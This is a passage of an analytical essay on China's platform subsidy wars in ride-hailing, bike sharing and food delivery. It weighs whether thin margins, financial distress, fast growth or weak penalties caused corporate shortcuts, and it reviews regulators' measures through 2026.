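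Selling its bicycles wouldn't have helped ofo much. When Xiaoming, a smaller operator, went bankrupt owing deposits to 125,000 people, a recycling company agreed to pay 12 yuan for each bicycle (Yicai Global's *Bankrupt Xiaoming Bike Still Owes USD3.7 Million in User Deposits*). At that price, ofo would have had to sell almost 100 million bicycles to refund everyone waiting in December 2018.

### Habits and insolvency

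Didi's failure suggests that habits formed in a race can outlast it. The photos and tags dated from 2015, when Didi was fighting Uber, and the trade in driver registrations went back to 2014. In 2018, Huang still ran Hitch and Didi still measured success by growth. Removing Uber as a rival hadn't changed either of these, and it gave nobody at Didi a reason to rebuild the complaints system.

Didi still faced some competitive pressure in 2018. Meituan had entered ride-hailing, and Didi spent 11.7 billion yuan on subsidies and discounts in the first half of the year and lost 4 billion, according to Dai's *China's Didi Chuxing discloses US$585m loss in first half amid safety crisis*. Competition for drivers and passengers may therefore have discouraged stricter rules in 2018, as in 2015. But Hitch was reportedly Didi's only profitable service (KrASIA's *Didi loses $584m in first half 2018* (2018)),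 so losses on Hitch rides can't have forced Didi to neglect complaints.

Didi's dominance is another possible explanation. Most passengers had no equally large service to switch to, so Didi could respond to them badly without losing many of them. That would explain the poor customer service, but not the photos and tags, which date from when Didi still had strong competitors.

Didi could also have paid for better safety. At about 30 million rides a day, its subsidies came to roughly 2.20 yuan a ride, while the 2 billion yuan it set aside for safety improvements in 2019 came to about 0.18 yuan. Cutting subsidies by less than a tenth would have covered the safety budget. By March 2020 Didi was setting new growth targets, which TechNode (2020) took as a sign that it was turning back to expansion.

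ofo had no such choice by the end of 2018, and a company close to insolvency has a reason to spend its customers' money even if its managers were once careful. Suppose it owes 2 billion yuan in deposits, has 1 billion left, and sees a one-in-ten chance that spending the billion will keep it going until an investor rescues it. If it refunds customers instead, they get half their money back and the owners get nothing. If it spends the money, the owners have a 10% chance of keeping a valuable company, and in the other nine cases the customers lose everything. The temptation grows as the cash runs out, whether or not a rival is still spending. Keeping the deposits in an account that ofo couldn't draw on would have removed it.

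## Did thin margins cause the shortcuts?

ofo had almost no cash left when it failed to return its customers' deposits. Pinduoduo, which listed thousands of fake cake shops, earns billions of yuan a quarter. A common Chinese explanation would treat the two companies alike. 马, writing for the business news service Yicai, describes a vicious circle in which firms sell below cost to win market share, profits shrink across the industry, and firms then cut costs and quality to survive. SAMR began its campaign against involution on this reasoning.

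Three other explanations are possible. A company may take shortcuts because it is running out of money, whatever its prices. It may be growing faster than it can hire people to check sellers and answer complaints. Or it may expect to go unpunished.

### What each explanation implies

If price competition caused the shortcuts, they should have begun when the subsidies did and eased when the subsidies fell. They should also have been worst where profit per order was lowest, even inside a rich company, because a manager judged on that profit has a reason to save a little on every order.

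If financial distress caused the shortcuts, they would appear when cash ran low, perhaps after the subsidies had ended. A firm close to insolvency values cash today above its customers' trust next year. Meituan and Alibaba would be mostly free of shortcuts. Distress affects the whole company, and a firm that may not exist next year gains little from its reputation, so things that customers notice should also get worse.

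If fast growth caused the shortcuts instead, they would appear in slow, careful work at profitable and unprofitable firms alike. A company that doubles its orders in a few months needs many more people to vet sellers, and trained staff take time to find even when money is plentiful. The shortcuts would fade as growth slowed, unless the company never went back to do the work it had skipped.

If weak detection or liability caused the shortcuts, firms took them because the expected penalty (the chance of getting caught multiplied by the punishment) was smaller than the gain. The shortcuts would then exist before, during and after a subsidy war, at rich firms as well as poor ones, and only where customers and inspectors rarely look. Higher penalties would reduce them even if margins stayed the same.

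| | Timing | Firm's finances | Could customers see the cut? | Penalty expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If price competition was the cause | Begins and ends with the subsidies | Losing money on each order, though perhaps rich overall | No, or it would lose orders | Less than the saving |
| If distress was the cause | When cash runs short | Close to insolvency | Sometimes | Irrelevant, because the firm can't pay |
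| If fast growth was the cause | When sign-ups outrun staff | Any | Usually not | Less than the cost of delay |
| If weak detection or liability was the cause | At any time | Any | No | Very small |
| Ghost takeaways | Before and during the war | Pinduoduo very profitable; Meituan and JD.com losing money on meals | No | At most 200,000 yuan |
| Hitch | Photos and tags from 2015; ignored complaint in 2018 | Didi losing money, Hitch reportedly profitable | Photos and tags yes, complaints handling no | Unclear |
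| ofo's deposits | 2018, after growth had slowed | Almost out of cash | No, until they asked for a refund | Little, with nothing left to seize |

Ghost takeaways fit the weak-liability explanation best. The seven platforms had about 9,700 ghost shops each on average, so a single fine of 200,000 yuan came to about 21 yuan a shop. If each shop sold 53 cakes and the app earned 50.40 yuan on each, as in SAMR's example, the platform gained about 2,700 yuan a shop. Even a platform certain to be caught would have come out far ahead. SAMR's example was an expensive cake, so 2,700 yuan is probably too high, but the conclusion would hold unless the figure were more than 100 times too high. The April 2026 penalties came to about 53,000 yuan a shop. At that level, a platform profits from listing a ghost shop only if the chance of getting caught is below about 5%.

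Price competition explains the kitchens better. The manager of the 200-shop bakery chain told 中国消费者报 that a proper cake shop needs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan of fittings and equipment, which its small rivals don't have. If a shop spends 400,000 yuan and sells 20 cakes a day for five years, that comes to about 11 yuan a cake. The three kitchens' bids in SAMR's example were 10 yuan apart, so a kitchen could win the order just by skipping that expense. The manager has an interest in complaining about cheap rivals, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

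By June 2026 the same newspaper found mostly packaged cakes on Pinduoduo, while Taobao and Tmall recommended mostly well-known chains. Higher penalties would explain this improvement, but SAMR had also stopped the platforms from adding cake shops. Better margins could have helped too, since Meituan was making money on restaurant meals again.

Fast growth explains Didi's overloaded complaints desk, but none of the four explanations fits the photos and tags well. Users could see them, and some presumably liked them. Distress clearly explains ofo's unpaid deposits, though weak rules also contributed by letting ofo spend the money.

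We can't use three notorious failures to separate causes that overlapped in time. Some studies of other industries isolate one cause by looking at what happened when it changed and the others did not.

### Car inspections at fixed prices

Governments often fix the price of a car inspection, so inspection stations can face strong competition without a price war. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 private stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. A test cost about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Stations couldn't undercut one another, but they could attract drivers by passing cars that should have failed. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and a garage could lose repair work worth far more than the fee.

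Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra rival led stations to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. Bennett and colleagues checked in several ways whether the cause was instead better cars in busy districts. In one check, stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had more stations nearby.

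The study also compared cars built before and after 2001. A mechanic can cheat by erasing a car's stored fault codes and testing it before its computer has finished checking itself again. This was easier with the older cars because New York allowed them more unfinished checks. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about a quarter of a percentage point but had almost no effect on newer ones, where cheating was harder.

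Each nearby rival made new stations more lenient, and the effect was about four times as large as at established stations. With no rivals, new stations were stricter than established ones by almost one percentage point. By these estimates, new stations were more lenient than established ones only when they had five or more rivals nearby, and the average station had fewer than two.

Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found a much larger effect in Chile. The transport ministry there uses tenders to set how many firms may inspect cars in each area and what they may charge. It added a competitor in 13 areas. The researchers used more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to compare the same vehicles and firms before and after the change. A new rival raised the existing firm's overall pass rate by almost 10 percentage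 points. The pass rate on the emissions test alone rose about 5 points from 90%, so the firm rejected about half as many polluting cars.

Pass rates began rising two quarters before the rival opened, which suggests firms were already building a reputation for easy passes. Air pollution nearby then rose by about 20%. Road accidents did not increase, perhaps because drivers noticed faulty brakes themselves and repaired them later.

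The first rival caused most of the damage. This may explain why the effect was small in New York, where most drivers already had several stations to choose from. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, they found almost no effect of competition there either. Yet many emissions readings in Chile were just below the legal limit, a sign of widespread cheating.

Lower prices did not make a test less profitable in either place. Rivals took customers, so a station's total profit may have fallen, but the studies show that competition can produce shortcuts without a price war. In both places, the person choosing the station wanted the shortcut, and other people breathed the resulting pollution.

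Platforms that vet sellers are in a similar position. A shop with a forged licence wants a lenient check and can register with another app if the first is strict, while the diner bears the risk. The takeaway owner in Chongqing who bought a forged licence to start trading sooner was choosing a platform much as a New York driver chooses a garage. Didi's drivers could also prefer the company that checked them less strictly.

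Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area a single inspection firm. Didi had most of the ride-hailing market after August 2016, and its checks were still poor two years later. But Didi had no supervisor comparable to Chile's ministry, which sets the price and can cancel a firm's concession.

Competition may also have encouraged carmakers to cheat. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes models, based on emissions measured outside the laboratory, in which stronger competition was associated with more cheating. This evidence is less direct because the researchers inferred the cheating from the emissions.

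### Airlines and supermarkets short of money

Profits could affect safety even without any change in competition. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Because accidents can cause losses, Rose compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin in the previous year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is compatible with anything from about 15% fewer accidents to no change.

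Good managers might make an airline both profitable and safe, which would produce the same correlation. Rose therefore looked at changes within each airline over time and found a larger, more precise effect. It appeared mainly at smaller airlines, and large ones showed no clear effect. Rose suggests the largest airlines may find it easier to finance safety, or that the federal regulator watches them more closely. Chinese kitchens resemble the smaller airlines, with little money in reserve and few inspectors watching. Pinduoduo had plenty of money but, until 2025, not much supervision of its cake shops.

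Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, as summarised by Brigham Young University, complicates the idea that thin margins cause shortcuts. Accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's goal. Each 10% deviation from the goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Managers who can still reach a target may cut back on safety to reach it, while those far below it have less to gain from doing so. By that reasoning, a company losing two yuan on every lunch isn't necessarily the most likely to take shortcuts.

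*How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2013) finds that financial distress also lowered the quality that airline passengers notice, measured by lost or delayed baggage and punctuality. Bankruptcy had a different effect, so financial trouble does not always affect quality in the same way.

Supermarkets give the clearest contrast between competition, which improved quality, and financial pressure, which reduced it. *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry* (Matsa, 2011) used the data behind the American consumer price index to measure how often products were out of stock. Competition from Walmart reduced these shortages by about a third at large chains, apparently because customers who found empty shelves could now shop elsewhere. *Running on Empty?* (Matsa, 2011) used the same measure and found that heavy debt made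 shortages more common, because firms were saving cash to pay their lenders.

The food delivery war looks more like the case of Walmart's arrival than the case of heavy debt. Meituan introduced an on-time guarantee and a faster service while it was losing billions of yuan. A company short of cash would probably have cut services like these.

### What buyers can see

Hospitals show why competition can improve one kind of quality and worsen another. Britain made its public hospitals compete for contracts in 1991, encouraged competition until 1995 and discouraged it after 1997. Propper, Burgess and Gossage, in *Competition and quality*, used these changes to study how competition affected deaths from heart attacks, measuring competition by the number of hospitals within 30 minutes' drive. Hospitals competed mainly on price, and buyers had little information about quality.

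Where competition between hospitals was stronger, waiting times fell and more heart attack patients died. Buyers could judge waiting lists much more easily than death rates. The harm may have been modest, since *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2004) estimated only a small effect for 1995 to 1998.

England tried hospital competition again in 2006, this time with centrally fixed prices and published information about the quality of care. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared 162 hospitals before and after the reform, according to how much competition each could face. Patients in areas with more potential competition became less likely to die, left hospital sooner and cost no more to treat.

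Fixed prices alone can't explain the better result, because New York's and Chile's inspection stations also had fixed prices. English patients wanted good treatment and could learn something about its quality, so hospitals gained by providing it. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, and the stations passed them. Competition tends to improve what the people choosing want and can see, and it may erode the rest.

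American airlines don't fit this pattern well. After the government stopped controlling fares in 1978, passengers thought some aspects of service became substantially worse, as Rose notes in another paper, but Rose found no rise in accident risk. Airlines had competed on service while the government kept them from competing on price, and afterwards many passengers probably preferred a cheaper ticket to better service. Accidents are public, and federal inspectors checked maintenance that passengers couldn't judge. Inspectors can therefore protect quality that customers can't see, even during a price war.

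Nobody did that job properly for Chinese diners before 2025. The Fudan University study of restaurant sales can't show whether diners' food became less safe.

### In defence of subsidy wars

The food delivery war made meals cheaper and increased orders, and some of that increase lasted. It also put pressure on Meituan, the dominant firm, which then treated its couriers somewhat better.

Evidence from American retailing supports this defence. *Consumer Benefits from Increased Competition in Shopping Outlets* estimates that households gained substantially when large discount stores spread. *The Competitive Effects of Entry* follows supermarkets over 11 years and finds that a Walmart opening within a mile cut an incumbent's revenue by 16% but didn't change its prices. Shoppers gained by having somewhere cheaper to go, as diners did when Alibaba and JD.com offered coupons. Stopping such contests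 in the name of quality would mostly protect the incumbents.

Restaurants paid for part of those coupons, though, and prices rose again later. The bargains also didn't always go to the people who bore the risks. Couriers, for instance, took risks on the road to deliver customers' lunches on time.

Platforms could have afforded both the discounts and the checks, so those objections don't justify stopping subsidy wars. Visiting a million restaurants once a year would cost about 0.003 yuan an order, against an average subsidy of roughly 3.5 yuan. Even with ten times as many restaurants, the cost would be under 0.03 yuan an order.

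### How much to blame on margins

Thin margins push a platform to cut costs, and they also give it less reason to protect its reputation. A platform that earns one yuan on an order loses less when a scandal drives a customer away than one that earns ten. This is the best argument for blaming margins, but it works only if customers find out about the shortcuts and can switch to another platform. Few diners knew about ghost shops, and Didi's passengers had few alternatives.

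Thin margins were the main cause of shortcuts at the kitchens that underbid one another for cake orders, and probably at some small restaurants squeezed by the delivery war. They explain little of the platforms' failure to check licences, since the checks cost almost nothing, or of the way Didi handled complaints about Hitch. ofo spent its customers' deposits because it was running out of money, and the subsidy war was a large part of the reason.

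The race for market share did more harm at the platforms than low prices did. It made every extra seller and driver valuable, and platforms faced only weak penalties for admitting them unchecked. Higher margins might have made this worse, because a platform that earns more on each order gains more from admitting a shop it should have rejected.

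## What regulators did, and when it worked

Governments can raise the penalties for taking shortcuts and slow the competition that makes shortcuts tempting. The ghost takeaway fines of April 2026 raised the penalties, but slowing the competition has proved harder. Since 2016, Chinese regulators have tried licensing rules, small fines, summonses, a new law and a national inquiry, but companies often kept spending on subsidies.

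### Ride-hailing

While Didi, Kuaidi and Uber were paying people to take rides, local transport officials fined drivers and seized cars for running illegal taxis. In January 2015 the Ministry of Transport said that private cars could not carry paying passengers through the apps, but drivers kept signing up with them. No national regulator penalised the companies for selling rides below cost.

On 28 July 2016 the ministry and six other government bodies gave ride-hailing legal status. From that November, companies would need a licence, and drivers would need three years' experience and no record of violent crime. The new measures also forbade companies to operate below cost to drive out rivals. On 1 August, Didi announced its purchase of Uber's Chinese business. Both companies had already been cutting subsidies, so there was very little below-cost pricing left for the ban to stop. The rules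 on drivers could have mattered more, but inspectors still found unauthorised drivers on Didi in 2018.

### Community group buying

SAMR, which the government had created in 2018 by merging older agencies, acted much sooner when the big platforms began selling groceries. In late 2020 they were offering vegetables and eggs for a fraction of their cost, and the state press worried about market stallholders who couldn't compete. On 22 December SAMR and the Ministry of Commerce called in Alibaba, Tencent, JD.com, Meituan, Pinduoduo and Didi and gave them a list of nine prohibited practices, including selling below cost, fixing prices with rivals, merging without permission and using customers' data to charge loyal customers more.

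On 3 March 2021 SAMR fined five companies over their prices. The grocery services of Meituan, Pinduoduo and Didi and a startup called Shihuituan each had to pay 1.5 million yuan, and a smaller startup, Shixianghui, 500,000. Meituan lost about 38 billion yuan on its newer businesses that year, so its fine equalled roughly 20 minutes of those losses. The fines were small partly because China's Price Law sets the largest ones as a multiple of a company's illegal gains, and a company selling at a loss has no such gains.

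The companies left the market over several years, in an order the fines don't explain. Tongcheng Life, which wasn't among the five companies fined in March 2021, filed for bankruptcy that July. Shihuituan, which SAMR fined again in May, shrank during the summer and closed in 2022. Didi withdrew its service from most regions in the second half of 2021. Meituan and Pinduoduo, which were fined the same amount as Shihuituan in March, carried on. They had far more money, which seems to be why they survived.

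Meituan didn't give up most of its grocery regions until June 2025, more than four years after the fine, and probably partly because it was by then spending heavily to defend its food delivery business. In November 2026 its chief executive, Wang Xing, called the grocery service a very big mistake. A Huxiu column on his remarks explains that Meituan had copied its approach to meal delivery, subsidizing orders first and expecting profits to follow. But vegetables are cheap and they rot, and every step between the warehouse and the customer costs money, so growth didn't necessarily reduce losses.

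### The antitrust campaign of 2021

In 2021 SAMR also imposed its first large fines on internet companies. In April it fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, equal to 4% of the company's Chinese sales in 2019. In October it fined Meituan 3.4 billion yuan, or 3% of its Chinese sales in 2020, and ordered it to return 1.29 billion yuan in deposits to merchants. SAMR fined both companies for pressing merchants to stay off rival platforms, not for charging low prices.

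These cases made it easier for restaurants to work with several platforms. That probably helped JD.com sign up Meituan's restaurants in 2025, so the campaign may have contributed to the next subsidy war. If so, the regulator succeeded, because diners and couriers both gained when Meituan faced stronger rivals.

The Anti-Monopoly Law was a poor tool for stopping the subsidies that followed. It forbids selling below cost without good reason, but only by a dominant firm, and it presumes a firm is dominant if it has at least half the market. In February 2025, only Meituan met that threshold, and it was defending itself against competitors. JD.com had no market share, and Ele.me had about a quarter.

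### The summonses of 2025

SAMR called in JD.com, Meituan and Ele.me in May 2025, three months after JD.com began recruiting restaurants. It told them to compete fairly and protect consumers and couriers, according to the AI-generated timeline published with Caixin's *Beijing Tightens Scrutiny of Food Delivery Giants Amid Price Wars* (2026). In early July Alibaba announced its 50-billion-yuan subsidy programme.

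SAMR summoned the three again on 18 July. China Daily (2025) reports that in August all three promised to rein in aggressive discounts and resist "disorderly and vicious competition". Taobao Flash Sale had its busiest day that month, and the July to September quarter was the most expensive of the war. On 9 September SAMR's spokesperson, Wang Qiuping, told a press briefing that the agency had secured public pledges against "malicious subsidies", according to Caixin's *China’s Regulator Ramps Up Push to Curb Food Delivery Subsidy War* (2025).

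The pledges named no amounts and set no penalty for breaking them. In a war of attrition, each company would stop if its rivals stopped first, but a promise they can break without penalty gives none of them a reason to go first. SAMR could have helped by publishing each company's weekly subsidies, so that the three could see one another cutting back. It didn't, though publishing them might also have made it easier for the companies to fix prices.

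On 24 September SAMR began consulting on guidelines for platform fees and promotions (Caixin, *Beijing Targets Food Delivery Giants With Sweeping Regulatory Overhaul*, 2025). A voluntary national standard on similar subjects followed in December. Meituan, JD.com and Taobao all said they would adopt it (Cheng, *New rules for food delivery sector*, 2025).

### A new law and a national inquiry

The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law took effect in October 2025. Article 14 forbids platforms from forcing merchants, openly or covertly, to sell below cost under the platform's pricing rules. Article 15 forbids large companies from using their money, technology or influence to impose unreasonable terms on small ones, such as long payment delays.

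Article 14 would clearly cover the 1.25-yuan dumplings, since the restaurant had never agreed to the discount. It is less clear whether the article covers a discount that the platform pays for itself. Zhang and Song read it broadly, as covering any below-cost price that a platform dictates, even if the merchant receives a subsidy in return. The maximum fine is 2 million yuan. Alibaba was spending several times that amount every hour that summer, and the grocery services had paid slightly less than the maximum in 2021.

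On 9 January 2026 the office of the State Council's Anti-Monopoly and Anti-Unfair Competition Commission, which coordinates several ministries, announced an inquiry into competition in food delivery. The inquiry assessed the whole market and was not a case against any company, so it could not end in a fine, but its findings became the official justification for the draft rules that followed in June.

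Two months later the state newspaper Economic Daily called on the companies to stop, arguing that their discounts were holding back the recovery in consumer spending. Trivium China's *Beijing pressures platforms to end the food delivery price war* (2026), a briefing by a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, said that SAMR's repeated warnings had no effect. Trivium China considered Alibaba the company most responsible for prolonging the war and expected it to face a formal investigation first. But the companies were already spending much less than in the summer, so the war was weaker than the briefing implies.

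### The ten draft rules

On 17 June 2026 SAMR published ten draft rules on food delivery subsidies and invited comments until 17 July. The rules are based on five existing laws, covering monopolies, unfair competition, prices, e-commerce and food safety.

The draft would ban platforms from using what Xu translates as "long-term, large-scale" subsidies to restrict competition or disrupt the market. They could not use their rules, algorithms or control over which shops customers see to push merchants into a promotion, and could not make merchants or couriers pay for it. They also could not sell below cost or cause merchants to do so. 东方财富网's *烧掉1000亿元却没有赢家 外卖补贴大战迎来监管终局* (2026), a reprint of an article by the Shanghai news site 上观新闻, adds that platforms would not be allowed to stop merchants from working with a rival.

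The clause on costs addresses how platforms split the cost of subsidies with merchants. In one scheme that Beijing's regulator published in March 2026, the platform's contribution started at 1 yuan when the merchant contributed 6, and at 2 yuan when the merchant contributed 8 (央视新闻). According to 东方财富网, platforms and merchants split coupons equally at the start of the subsidy war, but later a merchant might pay 15 yuan of an 18-yuan coupon. Merchants would gain from a ban on such terms even if the subsidies continued.

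Platforms would also have to announce each campaign at least seven days in advance, according to *China targets food-delivery subsidies with proposed disclosure rules* (Li, 2026). They would have to state where the money came from, how much they would spend and how the campaign might affect rivals, merchants, couriers and customers, and publish an assessment afterwards.

Disclosure could shorten subsidy wars, because companies such as Alibaba would find it harder to hide how much they were willing to spend. If budgets were public, the company with the smaller one would often do better to leave at the start. But a platform could publish the budget for one campaign and announce another when the money ran out. A week's notice of a campaign would also give rivals time to match the offer, or to agree quietly that nobody would make one.

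Capping the size of subsidies may not reduce total spending. In the war of attrition between two equal firms described earlier, the market was worth 100 billion yuan and each firm spent 10 billion a quarter, so the war lasted five quarters on average and cost 100 billion in total. If the regulator halves each firm's spending to 5 billion a quarter, staying in costs less, so each firm is half as likely to quit in any given quarter. The war then lasts ten quarters on average and still costs 100 billion. Halving subsidies would still do some good, because real firms also run out of cash or patience and smaller subsidies disrupt restaurants less. But the ban on long-term subsidies is more likely to shorten a war than the ban on large ones.

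The rule on where subsidy money comes from may matter most for future competitors. Trivium China's *Beijing writes the rulebook for the food-delivery subsidy war* (2026) says platforms would have to fund subsidies from their own profits. 央视新闻 quotes looser wording, which allows operating profits "and other" lawful funds. Under a strict reading, Didi, ofo, Mobike and Uber's Chinese business could not have offered their subsidies, because investors paid for nearly all of them. JD.com could still have used its retail profits to subsidise its entry into food delivery, but a startup could not have done the same. Yin (2026), in *New rules worked out to tighten scrutiny of food delivery platforms*, quotes the industry analyst Liu Dingding, who expects the rules to protect smaller players from price wars. The rules would protect only small platforms that could attract customers without discounts.

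The regulator would also have to decide what counts as the cost of a meal. Delivering a meal on a rainy evening takes more of a courier's time than delivering the same meal at noon, and much of a platform's spending on software and staff doesn't belong to any single order. Companies don't report profit per order on a common basis either. SAMR is working on a revision of the Price Law that would define below-cost selling more clearly, according to 马.

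SAMR has presented the draft as narrow. A week after the agency published it, its antitrust account on WeChat carried two expert commentaries saying the draft targets large, prolonged campaigns, according to MLex's *China highlights targeted, not blanket oversight of delivery subsidies* (2026). The commentaries also discussed platforms that pay for subsidies in one market with profits from another, which is how Alibaba financed its meal-delivery subsidies.

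The rules are probably not yet in force. SAMR said in June that it would revise the draft in response to comments and finalise it quickly. At the end of November the 虎嗅网 column still described it as a proposal, and SAMR doesn't appear to have published a final version since.

### The cases of September 2026

On 19 September 2026 Beijing's market regulator announced investigations into Meituan's Beijing Sankuai, Alibaba's Hangzhou Taomei, and the travel sites Tongcheng and Tujia. Xinhua described all four as online hotel and travel booking platforms, so the cases are not a further step against food delivery.

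The headline of the Straits Times' *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026) is also misleading, because the regulator cited the Anti-Unfair Competition Law and the E-Commerce Law, not the Anti-Monopoly Law. The Anti-Monopoly Law had recently cost Trip.com, a larger competitor of the companies under investigation, 5.2 billion yuan over what SAMR called a monopoly in hotel booking. Meituan, Tongcheng, Tujia and Hangzhou Taomei all said they were cooperating. The regulator hadn't specified what they were suspected of doing, and it doesn't seem to have announced an outcome by early December.

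### Who ended the food delivery war?

The table sets each measure against what the companies were spending at the time.

| Date | Measure | Penalty attached | Subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | First summons | None | Rising, with Alibaba's programme to follow in July |
| 18 July 2025 | Second summons | None | At their highest from July to September |
| 24 September 2025 | Draft guidelines on fees and promotions | None | Companies began cutting them in late September |
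| October 2025 | Revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law | Up to 2 million yuan for forcing sales below cost | Lower in October and November than in the summer |
| 9 January 2026 | State Council commission's inquiry | None | Just over 10 billion yuan from January to March, against an average of 48 billion a quarter from April to December 2025 |
| 17 June 2026 | Ten draft rules | Not yet in force | Meituan had already made a profit on restaurant meals in April and May |

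The summonses didn't end the war, and the June rules came too late to do so. Quarterly subsidies had fallen by more than 75% months before SAMR published the rules. The best evidence that regulators made a difference is that the companies began to retreat within days of the draft guidelines in late September, and that the steepest estimated fall in spending coincided with the January inquiry.

Financial pressure explains the September retreat at least as well as regulation does, because the companies' profits had fallen over the summer. They published their second-quarter results in August, and operating profit at Meituan's core local businesses was down 75.6%, according to the digest published with Caixin's article on the September briefing. The following quarter was worse. 东方财富网 puts 2025 losses at 87 billion yuan for Alibaba's rapid delivery, 46.6 billion for JD.com's new businesses and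 23.4 billion for Meituan as a whole. Demand also falls after the summer, when fewer people want iced tea, so a coupon in October brings in fewer orders than one in August.

The order in which the companies retreated also favours this explanation. Regulators summoned all three together and gave them the same message, so if pressure from Beijing had been decisive, they should have stopped together. JD.com, which had the least cash, retreated furthest, with daily orders falling from a peak of 25 million to about 9 million in early 2026. Alibaba, which had the most, was still losing money on rapid delivery in November 2026. Community group buying had followed much the same pattern. However, Alibaba also hoped to gain the most from its shopping app, which gave it another reason to stay.

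The State Council commission's inquiry may have mattered more than the summonses because it made restarting the war riskier. Meituan had wanted to stop for months, but it couldn't safely cut its coupons alone. The inquiry gave each company some reason to think its rivals would also hold back. It also gave managers who had promised investors a larger market share an excuse to stop paying for it. 东方财富网 similarly calls support for regulation the most dignified way out after such losses.

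The retreat has lasted so far. Meituan spent 27 billion yuan on marketing in the third quarter of 2026, about 23% of its revenue, down from about 35% a year earlier. 凤凰网财经 reports that Meituan expects its profit per order to improve markedly in the last quarter of 2026. But that depends as much on its rivals as on Meituan, since a new round of coupons from Alibaba would force it to respond. If the draft rules take effect, they will probably be useful mainly for preventing such a round.

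Regulators have had more success with conduct they could identify in a contract or a database. Alibaba and Meituan had to stop demanding exclusivity after 2021, and the platforms checked licences more carefully after the ghost takeaway case. In both cases the offence was specific and the fines reached billions of yuan. SAMR had no specific offence to cite, and no fines of that size, when it asked companies to compete less aggressively.

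### Should regulators protect margins?

Beijing thinks subsidies were useful when delivery apps were new but have since become harmful. A commentary in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily argues that early subsidies taught customers to use the apps and helped platforms reach an efficient size. Now that most potential customers have joined, platforms are mostly fighting over the same people. Customers may stop buying without a discount, producers may lose the incentive to do good work, and prices and quality may fall together. The commentary says the government isn't rejecting subsidies altogether.

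The Fudan University study found that restaurants earned less while serving more meals, and the China Hospitality Association has blamed the subsidies for slower growth across the restaurant trade since June 2025. Diners bought less as subsidies fell. Brokers estimate that Meituan delivered fewer meals in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, though orders across the industry in early 2026 were still well above their level before the subsidy war.

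Other parts of the official case are weaker. JPMorgan put Meituan's share of orders at about 75% before the war and 50% in late 2025, when the other two companies had 42% and 8%. 东方财富网 cites the late-2025 shares to argue that the companies spent 100 billion yuan and barely changed the market. But a market is much more competitive when its leader has half the orders rather than three quarters, and diners and restaurants can expect to benefit from that for longer than from the coupons.

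Beijing also expects companies to spend the money they save on innovation. Zhang and Song doubt this, noting that official documents don't explain how higher margins would lead to more research, or what innovation the government wants in food delivery. They guess it means delivery drones and robots. Companies that can't subsidize prices might even cut research to lower them.

Economists often describe the relationship between competition and innovation as an inverted U, with innovation highest when competition is moderate. A firm with no rivals has little reason to improve, and a firm whose rivals immediately copy everything earns nothing from improving. Zhang and Song see Beijing's policy as an attempt to move China away from the second situation. They agree that Chinese companies imitate one another too much, but they attribute this largely to weak patent protection and would strengthen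 that protection instead.

The end of the war has improved Meituan's profits, but it is too early to tell whether it will do much for research, and the company's accounts are only a very rough test. Meituan spent 7.7 billion yuan on research in the third quarter of 2026, little more than a quarter of what it still spent on marketing. 每经网 reports that the company expects to spend less on AI equipment in 2027 than in 2026, partly because it secured some computing capacity early.

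Zhang and Song worry more that companies will use the campaign to raise prices together. Delivery platforms, carmakers, and makers of cement and solar glass have all welcomed it eagerly, perhaps because they are tired of losing money, or perhaps because they hope for higher prices. At the order numbers of early 2026, every extra yuan that platforms earned per meal would cost diners, restaurants or couriers about 45 billion yuan a year. In its report on the first half of 2026, SAMR also listed 52 mergers it had finished reviewing in industries prone to involution, including cars, solar panels and batteries. It said it was helping companies use mergers to escape involution, which is an odd goal for an agency that also enforces competition law.

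The other danger they identify is regulatory capture. Regulators know less about a market than the companies in it and may come to rely on the leader's account. Meituan has already used the rules against a competitor, by paying a restaurant 5,000 yuan for evidence against Alibaba. The regulator was right to act on that evidence, but ten more rules would give Meituan many more violations to report. Any newcomer that undercuts the leader would break the ban on selling below cost almost at once, even if, like JD.com, it offered couriers better terms.

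Zhang and Song ask for narrow rules instead of a campaign across every industry, and part of SAMR's draft fits that description. Platforms shouldn't be able to make a restaurant sell dumplings at a loss, and banning this costs diners very little. The limits on how much a platform may spend, and on whose money it may use, are much harder to defend. The promised innovation hasn't arrived yet, but diners are already paying more. 虎嗅网 estimates that a lunch that cost eight or nine yuan during the war may now cost more than ten.

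## How the wars ended, and what followed

The ride-hailing war ended in two mergers, most of the group-buying sites closed, and Mobike's owners sold it to Meituan. Food delivery is unusual because all its main rivals are still in business. People expected prices to rise after each war, and they usually did. Whether the increases lasted depended largely on how easily new competitors could enter.

### Didi, Kuaidi and Uber

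Didi Dache and Kuaidi Dache began as apps for calling ordinary taxis. Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, backed Didi, and Alibaba backed Kuaidi. By early 2015 the two had together raised more than $1.5 billion, according to *China has a new taxi app monopolist* (Cendrowski, 2015). They spent more than $400 million on discounts in the first half of 2014. For a time Didi paid almost 20 yuan towards a ride in Beijing, where the first three kilometres cost 13 yuan, so short trips were free.

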